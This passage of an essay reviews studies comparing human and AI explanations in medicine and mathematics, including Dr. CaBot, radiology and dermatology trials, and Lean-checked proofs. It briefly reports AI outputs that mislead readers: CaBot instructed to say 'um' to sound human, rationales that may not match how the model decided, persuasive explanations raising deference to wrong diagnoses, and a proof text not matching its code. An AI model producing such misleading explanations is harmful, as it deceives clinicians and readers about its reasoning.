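*Perceptions of Annotated Explanations in Explainable AI* (de Zoeten, Ernst and Staegemann, 2025) compared explanatory notes written by people with notes written by ChatGPT. The notes accompanied the output of LIME, a program that gives each factor in a decision a number for its influence. Lay people often need a written note to make sense of such numbers. Readers had comparable perceptions of the system with either kind of note, and ChatGPT can write the notes immediately and much more cheaply.

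*Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025) showed 211 participants tweets sorted by whether they were about a disaster. The explanations were words picked out by either a person or a language model. Participants reported similar levels of trust and distrust in both cases, and rated the words as only moderately useful.

These results alone don't show that a hospital should let a language model write the notes that accompany a system's numbers. Both studies measured perceptions, and readers can be equally happy with a useful explanation and an empty one, as the pension experiment showed. Finding no clear difference also doesn't establish that two explanations are equally good. The experiment on book and beer reviews that Guo and colleagues re-analysed did measure decisions, but neither expert nor machine explanations changed accuracy much.

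### From lay readers to experts

The studies disagree about whether people or machines explain better, but in all of them the results depended a lot on how the researchers obtained the human explanations. People who clicked on a labelled photograph left out context that a stranger would need. People who had just compared two birds looked at the feature that distinguished the birds. Most people who had to justify an answer to a reading question copied out the relevant sentence. Few of these explainers had any reason to think about what a reader didn't know, whereas a specialist explaining a diagnosis to a colleague usually has one.

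Participants also had little need for the explanations. Anyone can recognise a lighthouse in a full photograph, and the readers in Pafla and colleagues' study could check each answer against a short passage. A radiologist is most likely to want an explanation when she can't settle the question by looking at the scan again.

Recognising the photographs does resemble expert work in one way, though. Almost every adult is an expert at recognising dining rooms and does it at a glance, without listing the clues, much as the physicians in the elbow study named the key finding at once. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that skill at recognising something doesn't make a person good at picking out what someone else needs to see. Radiologists may do better, because their training includes describing what they see to other doctors.

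Researchers could test this by showing radiologists small parts of chest scans, some chosen by a colleague and some by a system's map, and comparing their diagnoses. They would need to include scans that the colleague or the system had misread, to find out whether the chosen parts make the mistake easier or harder to notice. The test would still cover only the reasons visible in the scan, and a radiologist's reasons may also include an earlier scan or the patient's history.

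## Diagnostic explanations read by doctors

Doctors have long explained hard cases to each other in public. In a clinicopathologic conference, a physician who usually had no part in the patient's care receives a description of the case without the diagnosis, and reasons aloud in front of colleagues about what the illness could be. Richard Cabot, a Boston physician, began publishing these conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital in 1923, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* still prints them. Each published case includes the physician's differential diagnosis, which weighs the possible diseases against the evidence. Readers can compare this reasoning with the later test results and the final diagnosis.

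### Dr. CaBot

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, describe an AI system called Dr. CaBot that takes the physician's part. It runs on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and works in several steps:

1. CaBot receives the description of the case and searches more than 6,000 old cases for the two most similar ones, normally published within two years of the new one.
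2. It uses the differential diagnoses that physicians wrote for those two cases as models of style.
3. It searches about 1.6 million abstracts from leading medical journals, up to 25 times, for evidence to cite.
4. It writes its argument in continuous prose. Its instructions discourage bullet points, introductions and conclusions, which the published arguments don't have.
5. For the video version, o3 prepares slides and a script, and a speech program reads the script aloud. The researchers told o3 to include words like "uh" and "um".

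CaBot says "um" because it was instructed to sound human, though listeners usually take the word as a sign that a speaker is thinking. Its written argument may also be a poor guide to how o3 reached the diagnosis, since it was told to write in the style of an expert and nobody tested whether the argument matched the process that produced the diagnosis. This matters less at a conference than it would on a ward, because most of the argument explains the subject, and a doctor can check that explanation without knowing how o3 works.

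Buckley and colleagues gave five internal medicine physicians, three of them still in specialist training, pairs of differential diagnoses for 27 cases published since 2023. One text in each pair came from the journal and the other from CaBot, and the physicians had to say which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 judgements, or 26 per cent.

Guessing would have produced about 31 right answers. The readers got only 16, too few to be explained by bad luck, so they evidently could tell the texts apart but attached the wrong labels. Reversing all their answers would have made them right nearly three-quarters of the time. One reader described a human expert's text as "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and would have been shocked to learn that a physician wrote it. The readers may have assumed that the clearer text in each pair was the human one.

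For 22 of the cases, physicians also rated both texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification of the diagnosis, citations and how well they would engage a learner. Across 44 judgements, CaBot did better on all four. Buckley and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent but don't state average scores in the paper's text, so its size is unclear. The physicians' guesses about who wrote each text may also have affected the ratings. Hegdé and Bart's readers rated the same explanation higher when they believed an expert had written it, and most of CaBot's readers believed an expert had written CaBot's texts.

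The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the human authors were experts who had already presented the case to colleagues before writing it up. The researchers excluded cases that were mainly about treatment and those in which the expert already knew the answer, and the second exclusion makes the comparison fairer. But they also excluded cases in which the expert had used tools that CaBot lacked or had made figures or tables to support the argument. Leaving out explanations with figures removes some of what a good human explainer can do.

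CaBot's ratings probably don't just reflect better diagnoses, because in cases from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 reached the right diagnosis 87 per cent of the time and the conference experts 86 per cent. But o3 depends heavily on the written description. When it received only the images and tables from 356 cases, it put the right diagnosis first in 19 per cent. A radiologist who wants help with a scan that nobody has described yet would probably get a much worse explanation than these readers did.

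The comparison also used only five readers, and they only gave opinions. Nobody tested whether they understood the disease better after reading CaBot's text than after reading the expert's. Researchers could test this by giving each reader one of the two texts and then asking them to diagnose a new patient with a related illness. The readers should include specialists, because a general internist might miss an error about a rare heart disease that a cardiologist would notice.

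### Decisions made with machine explanations

Most studies of machine explanations in medical imaging report good results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, lists 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decisions. The effect was positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one, though this count gives small and large studies equal weight. The evidence on understanding is weaker. Many of the studies in the review relied on clinicians' ratings, and in one of these, clinicians' understanding often differed from their own assessment of it. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side and found none that tested whether clinicians understood the explanations.

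In two experiments published in 2026, doctors received the same kind of AI advice with or without written reasons, and the results seem to conflict. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms.

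One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye and many more in the liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. The three forms of advice for her case were quite different:

- The plain diagnosis, which 24 radiologists saw, was metastatic cancer that had probably started in the eye, possibly as a melanoma.
- The list of five possible diagnoses, which 30 radiologists saw, gave a short justification for each but didn't include melanoma.
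- The chain of thought, which 23 radiologists saw, named metastatic melanoma of the eye and went through the supporting findings one by one.

This chain of thought gave the diagnosis in its first sentence and the findings afterwards. Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, so this text is a written rationale. One heading was "Pathological Confirmation", but the description mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, and gave no results from that tissue.

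Radiologists who read the AI's chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with a plain diagnosis and 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses, but either of these gains could be due to chance. The radiologists rated all three forms about equally helpful, so the best form could not have been identified from their ratings.

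*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, without patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. An image-recognition model supplied a diagnosis and its confidence in it. Some physicians got no explanation with this, while others got a Grad-CAM map, three similar photographs or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

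Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points. With a written explanation, the gain was 17.7 points, the smallest among the four forms of AI assistance. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction.

The lay people had an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles, and got the opposite result. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 7.7 points and the prediction alone by 4.8. But the explanations made them follow the AI more whether or not it was right:

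| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the effects stayed the same size, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

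The two experiments on doctors differed in many other ways:

| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Radiologists, with 13.6 years' experience on average | Primary care physicians, with 6 years' experience on average |
| Material | Short history with CT or MRI scans | Photographs of skin |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4 | A separate image model |
| Source of the written reasons | GPT-4 | GPT-4V |
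| AI's diagnoses that were right | 75% (plain), 65% (first on the list), 80% (chain of thought) | About 79% with every kind of explanation |
| Order | One answer per case, with the AI's advice | Half the physicians answered before seeing the advice, half after |
| Gain from the diagnosis alone | 5.0 points | 25.8 points |
| Gain from the diagnosis with written reasons | 12.2 points (chain of thought) | 17.7 points |

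### Possible reasons for the different results

The most important difference between the studies is probably how the researchers produced the explanations. Xu and colleagues set the diagnosis first and then had GPT-4V write reasons for it, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different instruction for each form of advice, which changed its diagnoses as well as its reasons. The chains of thought were right in 16 of the 20 cases and the plain diagnoses in 15. That one extra correct answer could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points by which radiologists shown the chains of thought outperformed those shown plain diagnoses.

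Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with a plain diagnosis. They also analysed only the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. The radiologists got 94.0 per cent of these right with the chain of thought, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis, and the chain of thought had no statistically clear benefit. This second check makes fewer assumptions, but it drops the cases where the form of advice probably mattered most.

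A chain of thought seems no better than a plain diagnosis at helping radiologists spot errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time with a chain of thought, compared with between 25 and 31 per cent with a plain diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Spitzer and colleagues think the chain of thought helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right, but if so, the radiologists should have rejected more wrong diagnoses. With a list of five diseases, they followed wrong diagnoses between 63 and 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because the list looked complete. They also accepted a right diagnosis slightly more often when its chain of thought contained mistakes (94 per cent) than when it didn't (91 per cent), which isn't what one would expect if they were mainly checking the reasoning.

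The doctors' specialty could matter too. The radiologists were reading scans, as usual, whereas the primary care physicians were diagnosing skin diseases that a dermatologist would normally see. Chen, Feng and colleagues argued that readers need knowledge of their own to spot a model's errors from an explanation, and the radiologists had more of it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* gives some support to this idea. Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma did 2.8 percentage points better with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with one that didn't, so explanations can help with skin images, at least for specialists. However, the explanations and the task differed from those in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so expertise may not account for the whole difference.

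The reasons may have been easier to check in the experiment that used written descriptions than in the one that used photographs. A radiologist can compare a statement about a patient's blindness or liver masses with the written description. But to check a statement that a rash has an irregular border, a physician has to look at the photograph and make the same difficult judgement again. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern among students, who benefited from explanations of written arguments but not clearly from explanations of visual puzzles.

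The AI's error rate was similar in both experiments, so it explains little. The gap in accuracy between the AI and its readers differed more. Averaged over the four kinds of advice, the primary care physicians were right about a third of the time with AI help, but they would have been right about 79 per cent of the time if they had copied its answer. When the AI is that far ahead, anything that makes a doctor stop and think is likely to reduce accuracy. Copying would have been less wise outside the experiment, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI did well. Its general accuracy on the four main diseases was only 48 per cent.

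The physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong, which also casts doubt on one of the study's more reassuring findings. Xu and colleagues report that wrong AI advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and they credit the physicians' expertise. In Zewe's article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. But a doctor who swaps one wrong answer for another loses no accuracy, so these physicians could have accepted a good deal of bad advice without it showing in the results. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence for the effect of expertise, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

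Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she might be wrong can ask for a biopsy or refer the patient. In practice, that could matter more than a few extra right answers, though neither experiment measured patient outcomes.

The order of presentation doesn't seem to explain the difference in accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians who saw the AI's advice first ended up about as accurate as those who answered first. But order did affect deference. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and the share of such physicians was 19 percentage points higher when a written explanation came before their own answer than when it came after. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively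 Misinformed Patient*, the researchers hadn't expected such a clear effect in experienced clinicians. The radiologists never answered first, so some may have deferred more than they otherwise would have.

The experiments with physicians and radiologists may not disagree. Xu and colleagues' physicians did 8.1 points worse with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. For the radiologists, the estimated advantage of the chain of thought over the plain diagnosis ranges from 0.3 to 14.2 points. A true benefit of two or three points would fit both results, as well as the average gain of about three points that Khanna and colleagues found among medical students.

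### Advice from a colleague and from an AI

Neither experiment included reasons written by a doctor. It is hard to find trials that give clinicians both a human and a machine explanation of the same case and then measure their decisions. The closest is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, clinicians read descriptions of nine hospitalized patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged the first two without help, the next six with an AI's predictions, and the last with a consultation from a hypothetical colleague.

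The colleague advised on a different patient than the AI did, and always at the end. If clinicians did better with the colleague, that could be because the patient was easier to diagnose or because the clinicians had improved with practice. The researchers could have avoided both problems by having the colleague and the AI advise on the same patients, in random order.

In a trial of 457 clinicians reported by McKnight's Senior Living, 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. Systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

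The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models whose explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations should have revealed the bias as clearly as a map that highlights the letter on an X-ray film, but most of the damage the models did to clinicians' diagnoses remained. Perhaps clinicians didn't look closely at the highlighted areas, or didn't realise that the AI's answer depended on them.

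Lutton (2026) describes a newer trial, published in *JAMA Dermatology*, that compared human and machine help in naming skin conditions from the same photographs, though the participants were apparently lay people. Those who searched the web were right 7.9 per cent of the time, those who saw an AI's predictions 22.8 per cent, and those who used an interface that passed on the opinions of a panel of dermatologists 36.2 per cent. The last group may have done best because the dermatologists' diagnoses were right more often than the AI's, so the result isn't evidence that the dermatologists explained better.

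## Mathematical proofs read by mathematicians

When doctors do better with one explanation than with another, the reason may be that it came with more correct diagnoses. Researchers can rule this out in mathematics, because a computer can determine whether a theorem is true, and mathematicians can still ask whether the proof helps them understand why.

The difference appears even in school mathematics. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. We can prove this by noting that it holds for n = 1, and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A reader can check both steps and still wonder where the squares come from. It helps to lay out n² dots in a square and add a border along two adjacent sides, including the corner. The border has 2n + 1 dots, and the result is the next larger square. A reader who has seen this can work out that the even numbers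 build up rectangles in the same way, so that 2 + 4 + 6 is 3 × 4.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a language precise enough for a computer. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one called Lean, which dates from 2013 and saves mathematicians much of the work of rechecking their proofs by hand. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that this establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement is the theorem they meant, and whether it is new or important. Passing the check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

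Mathematicians faced this problem long before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check 1,936 cases. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes a more extreme example, a 2016 computer proof of about 200 terabytes. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that critics of the four-colour proof objected less to the machine than to what the proof left out. Haken said the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it.

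The Fields medalist William Thurston made the best-known case for understanding in a 1994 essay. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that Thurston thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. He measured their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. On this view, a proof is valuable mainly for what it helps people understand. Thurston also thought that the reliability of mathematics doesn't come primarily from formal checking.

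Even someone who only wants to use a theorem needs to understand its statement. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask mathematicians for answers. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) compares a result that nobody understands to a sealed box, because anyone who uses a theorem has to know what its assumptions mean and when they hold. Thurston argues for understanding the proof as well, since a researcher who does may be able to use its method on another problem.

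### A human proof that experts did not accept

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such triples have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

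In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, using a theory he had developed himself. Leading number theorists struggled to follow them. Two German specialists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, discussed the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018, then reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 that they thought no small modification could repair. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives a short history of the dispute. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, not a number theorist.

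Scholze and Stix simplified the argument by treating several copies of the same mathematical object as identical, and found that the key inequality then gave no useful information. Mochizuki published his own report on the discussions, in which he replied that the theory depended on keeping the copies distinct and that their simplification had removed the part that mattered.

In 2021 the journal of Mochizuki's institute published the papers. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him decided to publish them. According to Fukui, as of November 2026 the wider community still hadn't accepted the proof, and nobody had formalised it (written it out for a proof assistant to check).

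These readers had the advantages that people usually hope for from a human explanation. The author was available to answer follow-up questions, and they were among the best-qualified people in the world to understand his answers. It's harder to say whether the proof or the explanation failed, because a reader can't tell just from finding the text hard. If the proof has a gap, no exposition could have made it convincing, but if it's correct, its author has been unable to explain it to most of his peers for 14 years.

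Other human proofs needed more work before mathematicians accepted them. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from a referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. A proof's author also isn't always the person who explains it best. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 but never sent it to a journal. The community accepted it after other mathematicians wrote long accounts that checked the argument and filled in details.

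Human readers also miss mistakes. Fukui recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found an error in one of his own important papers years after publication. Voevodsky blamed the habit of judging technical arguments by their author's track record instead of checking them in detail.

Formalising a proof can show exactly where an argument is incomplete. Fukui had written 60 pages arguing that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal reviewer doubted the proof and suggested formalising it in Lean. To do this, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and he realised he had no proof of it. He had relied on certain formulas not being perfect squares as polynomials, but such a formula can still equal a square number for particular values of its variables. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet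 it equals 1 when t is 0. Lean did not explain this error to him.

### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, would give the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it and of a more general version, found with the company's AI model Claude. He posted 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a paper.

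The next day, Lean's developers and the community behind its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one of several independent checks. He compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, rechecked every file with the kernel, and had a second, independently written kernel check the result. All four steps finished without errors.

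People still had to check that the code proved the right theorem. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it years earlier. Fukui reports that two of them noticed that an early version depended on Lean's value for the Riemann zeta function at a point where mathematicians leave it undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false. It turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. A kernel could not have detected such an error, because it has no access to what people intended to write.

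Alpöge says he hasn't mastered the mathematics around the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said he hadn't posted a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler, and he intends to understand it, give talks about it and write it up properly.

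His note does hint at the main idea. For an easier, related problem, Sergei Stepanov had bounded the number of points on a curve by building a function that vanishes many times over at each of them. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to study the primes up to X. A specialist can learn something from this hint that she couldn't easily find in 17 million lines, but it is far from a proof.

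People and AI systems began producing shorter and more readable versions almost immediately:

| Date (November 2026) | Version | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Alpöge's Lean proof, 17 million lines | Any full written account |
| 22 | Rubinstein's draft guide, 265 pages | Proofs of 13 statements on which the argument rests |
| 22 | Preliminary note by Robin Zhang | A full exposition |
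| 25 | Shorter Lean proof, about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant to be more readable | An account in ordinary mathematical language |
| 26 | Read-through of the shorter proof by AI agents | A check of the text by a human referee |

Luke Sernau wrote the shorter proof with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, and it passed the checks too. According to its description, no mathematician has read it through. Yu and Jia had thought it plausible that AI proofs, unlike long human proofs, would resist this kind of compression. But this one shrank to less than a hundredth of its length in five days, at least in lines of code. The shorter version is easier to study, though a short proof can still be hard to understand.

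Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems, aiming to use the language of classical number theory. The guide works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written up, which helps readers decide how far to trust it. On 24 November, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to study the proof. One of its stated goals is to produce a version of the proof that people can read.

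Fukui calls the gap between certainty and understanding a debt, and argues that someone has to close it because methods spread only through people who understand them. That seems less certain after this proof. Claude helped to adapt a method from one setting to another, so an AI system might apply the new idea elsewhere before any person understands it. This might undermine the practical claim that progress depends on human understanding, but it would not undermine Thurston's argument, which rests on what mathematics does for people.

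A written account can also fail to match the proof that a computer has checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean code. Torres writes that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the text and the code don't correspond. A reader could therefore find the text convincing and take the Lean check as support for it, although the computer had checked a different argument. Any future guide to the Riemann proof faces the same risk, which its authors can reduce by linking each step of the text to the code that proves it.

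### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from the human ones

The Lean code was never meant for reading, so it isn't a fair sample of how machines explain mathematics. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks at proofs in ordinary language instead. Three models wrote proofs of all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, which the paper compares with Thomas Heath's classic English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

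For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, including Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and all earlier propositions. It didn't receive Euclid's proof, though it had probably seen the *Elements* in training. An AI judge checked the proofs, and two human experts reviewed every proof it marked wrong and a sample of the others. They confirmed between seven and ten errors in each Opus run, and Opus then fixed them. The AI judge found no errors in the two newer models' proofs.

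The researchers measured the similarity of two proofs of the same proposition by dividing the number of sources that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites three sources, another cites five and they share two, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Proofs from the Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Euclid's. Some of this difference arises because the Opus proofs all come from the same model, but different models' proofs also generally resembled each other more than they resembled Euclid's.

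The researchers also measured citation distance, which is how many propositions back a cited result appears. For example, Proposition 4 of Book IV cites Proposition 16 of Book III, which is 25 propositions earlier.

| | Euclid, in Heath's translation | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a proof | 314 words | 568 words |
| Citations to definitions and basic assumptions | 13% | About 40% |
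| Mean citation distance | 86.3 | 111.2 |
| Median citation distance | 38 | 61 |

Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". A clear example is Proposition 18 of Book V, which states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems, while the AI proof verifies the result directly from the definition of equal ratios. The two proofs have no citations in common. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference to its citations overall.

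These measurements partly reflect how Euclid and the models cite. Euclid often uses definitions without mentioning them, whereas the researchers told the models to list everything they used. The researchers also counted the basic assumptions as being at the start of the book, so a late proof that cites one adds a large distance. However, the AI proofs still cited material further back when the researchers counted only citations from one proposition to another. The bigger limitation is that Euclid was the only human author. A modern mathematician's proofs might differ from his as much as the models' did.

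Li and colleagues infer that these habits make AI proofs harder to read, because readers have to recall more distant material and keep track of more connections. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it on readers. The effect could also depend on the reader. An expert who knows Euclid's three theorems would probably prefer his shorter route, while a student who knows only the definition might find the AI's version easier. The researchers could test this by giving mathematicians one of the two proofs and then asking them to prove a related proposition without it.

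### Smooth writing and useful friction

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026) finds that AI systems write mathematics with nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting. But they often explain trivial steps at length and rush or even obscure the most interesting ones. They also tend not to relate a result to earlier work, or to give an overview that would help a reader decide whether the proof is worth reading.

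Other mathematicians have made similar complaints about the many results that OpenAI released in October 2026. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that authors must at least explain what they did and which steps needed new ideas. Huiberts counts 372 results spread over 719 documents and says the documents don't properly credit the ideas in them. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited mathematicians to help rewrite the texts because the texts can be hard to understand. These critics knew that a machine had written the texts, so their opinions don't show how AI writing would compare with typical human papers in a blinded test.

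First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, produced more systematic evidence. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition. Tao reports that in the project's second batch, seven of ten problems received at least one solution that needed only minor revisions or none. At least some AI proofs are therefore written well enough to satisfy a specialist. But these are ratings, and nobody tested what the referees could do with the ideas afterwards.

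Tao's most original point is that exposition can be too polished. When people write up a proof, the parts they found difficult usually leave traces, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces show the reader where to slow down. A very smooth text presents the easy and hard steps as equally simple, so it can be easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which frustrated him so much when he was young that he covered a page with annotations. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out.

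This fits the earlier finding that people's reasoning tends to become muddled when it goes wrong, while language models' reasoning stays coherent, so the reader again loses a clue to where the trouble is. But Tao's evidence is his own experience, and he was an exceptionally able reader. Others may have given up on Bourgain's papers. Difficulty also doesn't reliably lead to understanding. Mochizuki's papers were very hard to read, and most readers never came to understand them.

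An AI system could easily imitate such traces, just as Dr. CaBot says "um" because it is instructed to. An apology before a lemma helps only if the lemma is hard for the author or for readers. A model might identify the hard steps by marking those where its attempts failed most often. Tao notes that human authors can also describe their false starts, while current AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem.

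He suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann hypothesis is certainly true but its proof is unfinished. The rule would protect readers, but it tests only whether the author can explain the proof. Mochizuki could talk about his proof for days, but his visitors still left unconvinced.

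### Whether machines will learn to explain proofs

Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, doubts that AI will explain proofs well in the foreseeable future. AI systems have become much better at autoformalization, which turns ordinary mathematics into code that a computer can check. Farmer contrasts this with what he calls autoexplanation, which turns a checked proof into something that communicates its ideas. He thinks a program can fairly easily translate the code into English sentences, but that the result will be as focused on certification as the code was. A good explanation requires a deep understanding of both the mathematics around the proof and its readers, which he thinks takes human creativity and intelligence.

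Gamburd quotes Doğan, who asks why machines should stay bad at explaining. Farmer gives good reasons to think that explaining is hard, but not that it will remain beyond machines. People once thought that finding deep proofs also took human creativity. Tao assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon be able to do much research-level mathematics, and notes that its exposition should then improve considerably.

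Gamburd offers a different reason for pessimism. Developers train models on mathematics partly because a proof checker can automatically verify whether a proof is right. Clear and unreadable proofs get the same reward, so the training does not favor clear ones. Developers could change that training. When Shu and colleagues rewarded a model for helping readers decide correctly, its explanations helped more than those of a model trained on what readers preferred. Their readers only had to spot AI-written posts, though, and had thousands of cases with known answers.

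Mathematicians' time is much scarcer, and no proof assistant's kernel can check whether an explanation has worked. Developers would do better to reward explanations that let a reader prove something new than those that mathematicians rate as clear, because rewarding high ratings could produce the smoothness that Tao warns about. Another AI system could stand in for the reader in early training, much as a weaker version of AlphaZero did in the chess study. People would still have to test the explanations, because a model may be able to use one that would be useless to a mathematician.

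Human authors also have weak incentives to explain proofs. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says mathematicians complain privately about an obsession with being first to prove a theorem, when much of the hard work lies in making sense of existing results. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. If universities did this, more mathematicians could spend a year explaining a proof by someone else, or by a machine, without hurting their careers.

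Researchers may soon be able to compare human and machine explanations of the Riemann hypothesis directly. If the Polymath project succeeds, number theorists will have an account written by people, and AI systems will probably have written several of their own. Researchers could give each account to a different group of specialists, without saying who wrote it, and see which group is better at applying the method to a problem new to them.

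## Descriptions of what parts of a neural network do

Explanations of the parts of a neural network are easier to test than explanations of proofs, because anyone with access to the network can run it and see when a part responds. The experts here are interpretability researchers, who rely on short descriptions such as "responds to texts about bone tissue". Networks have too many parts for people to describe by hand, so AI systems write most of these descriptions.

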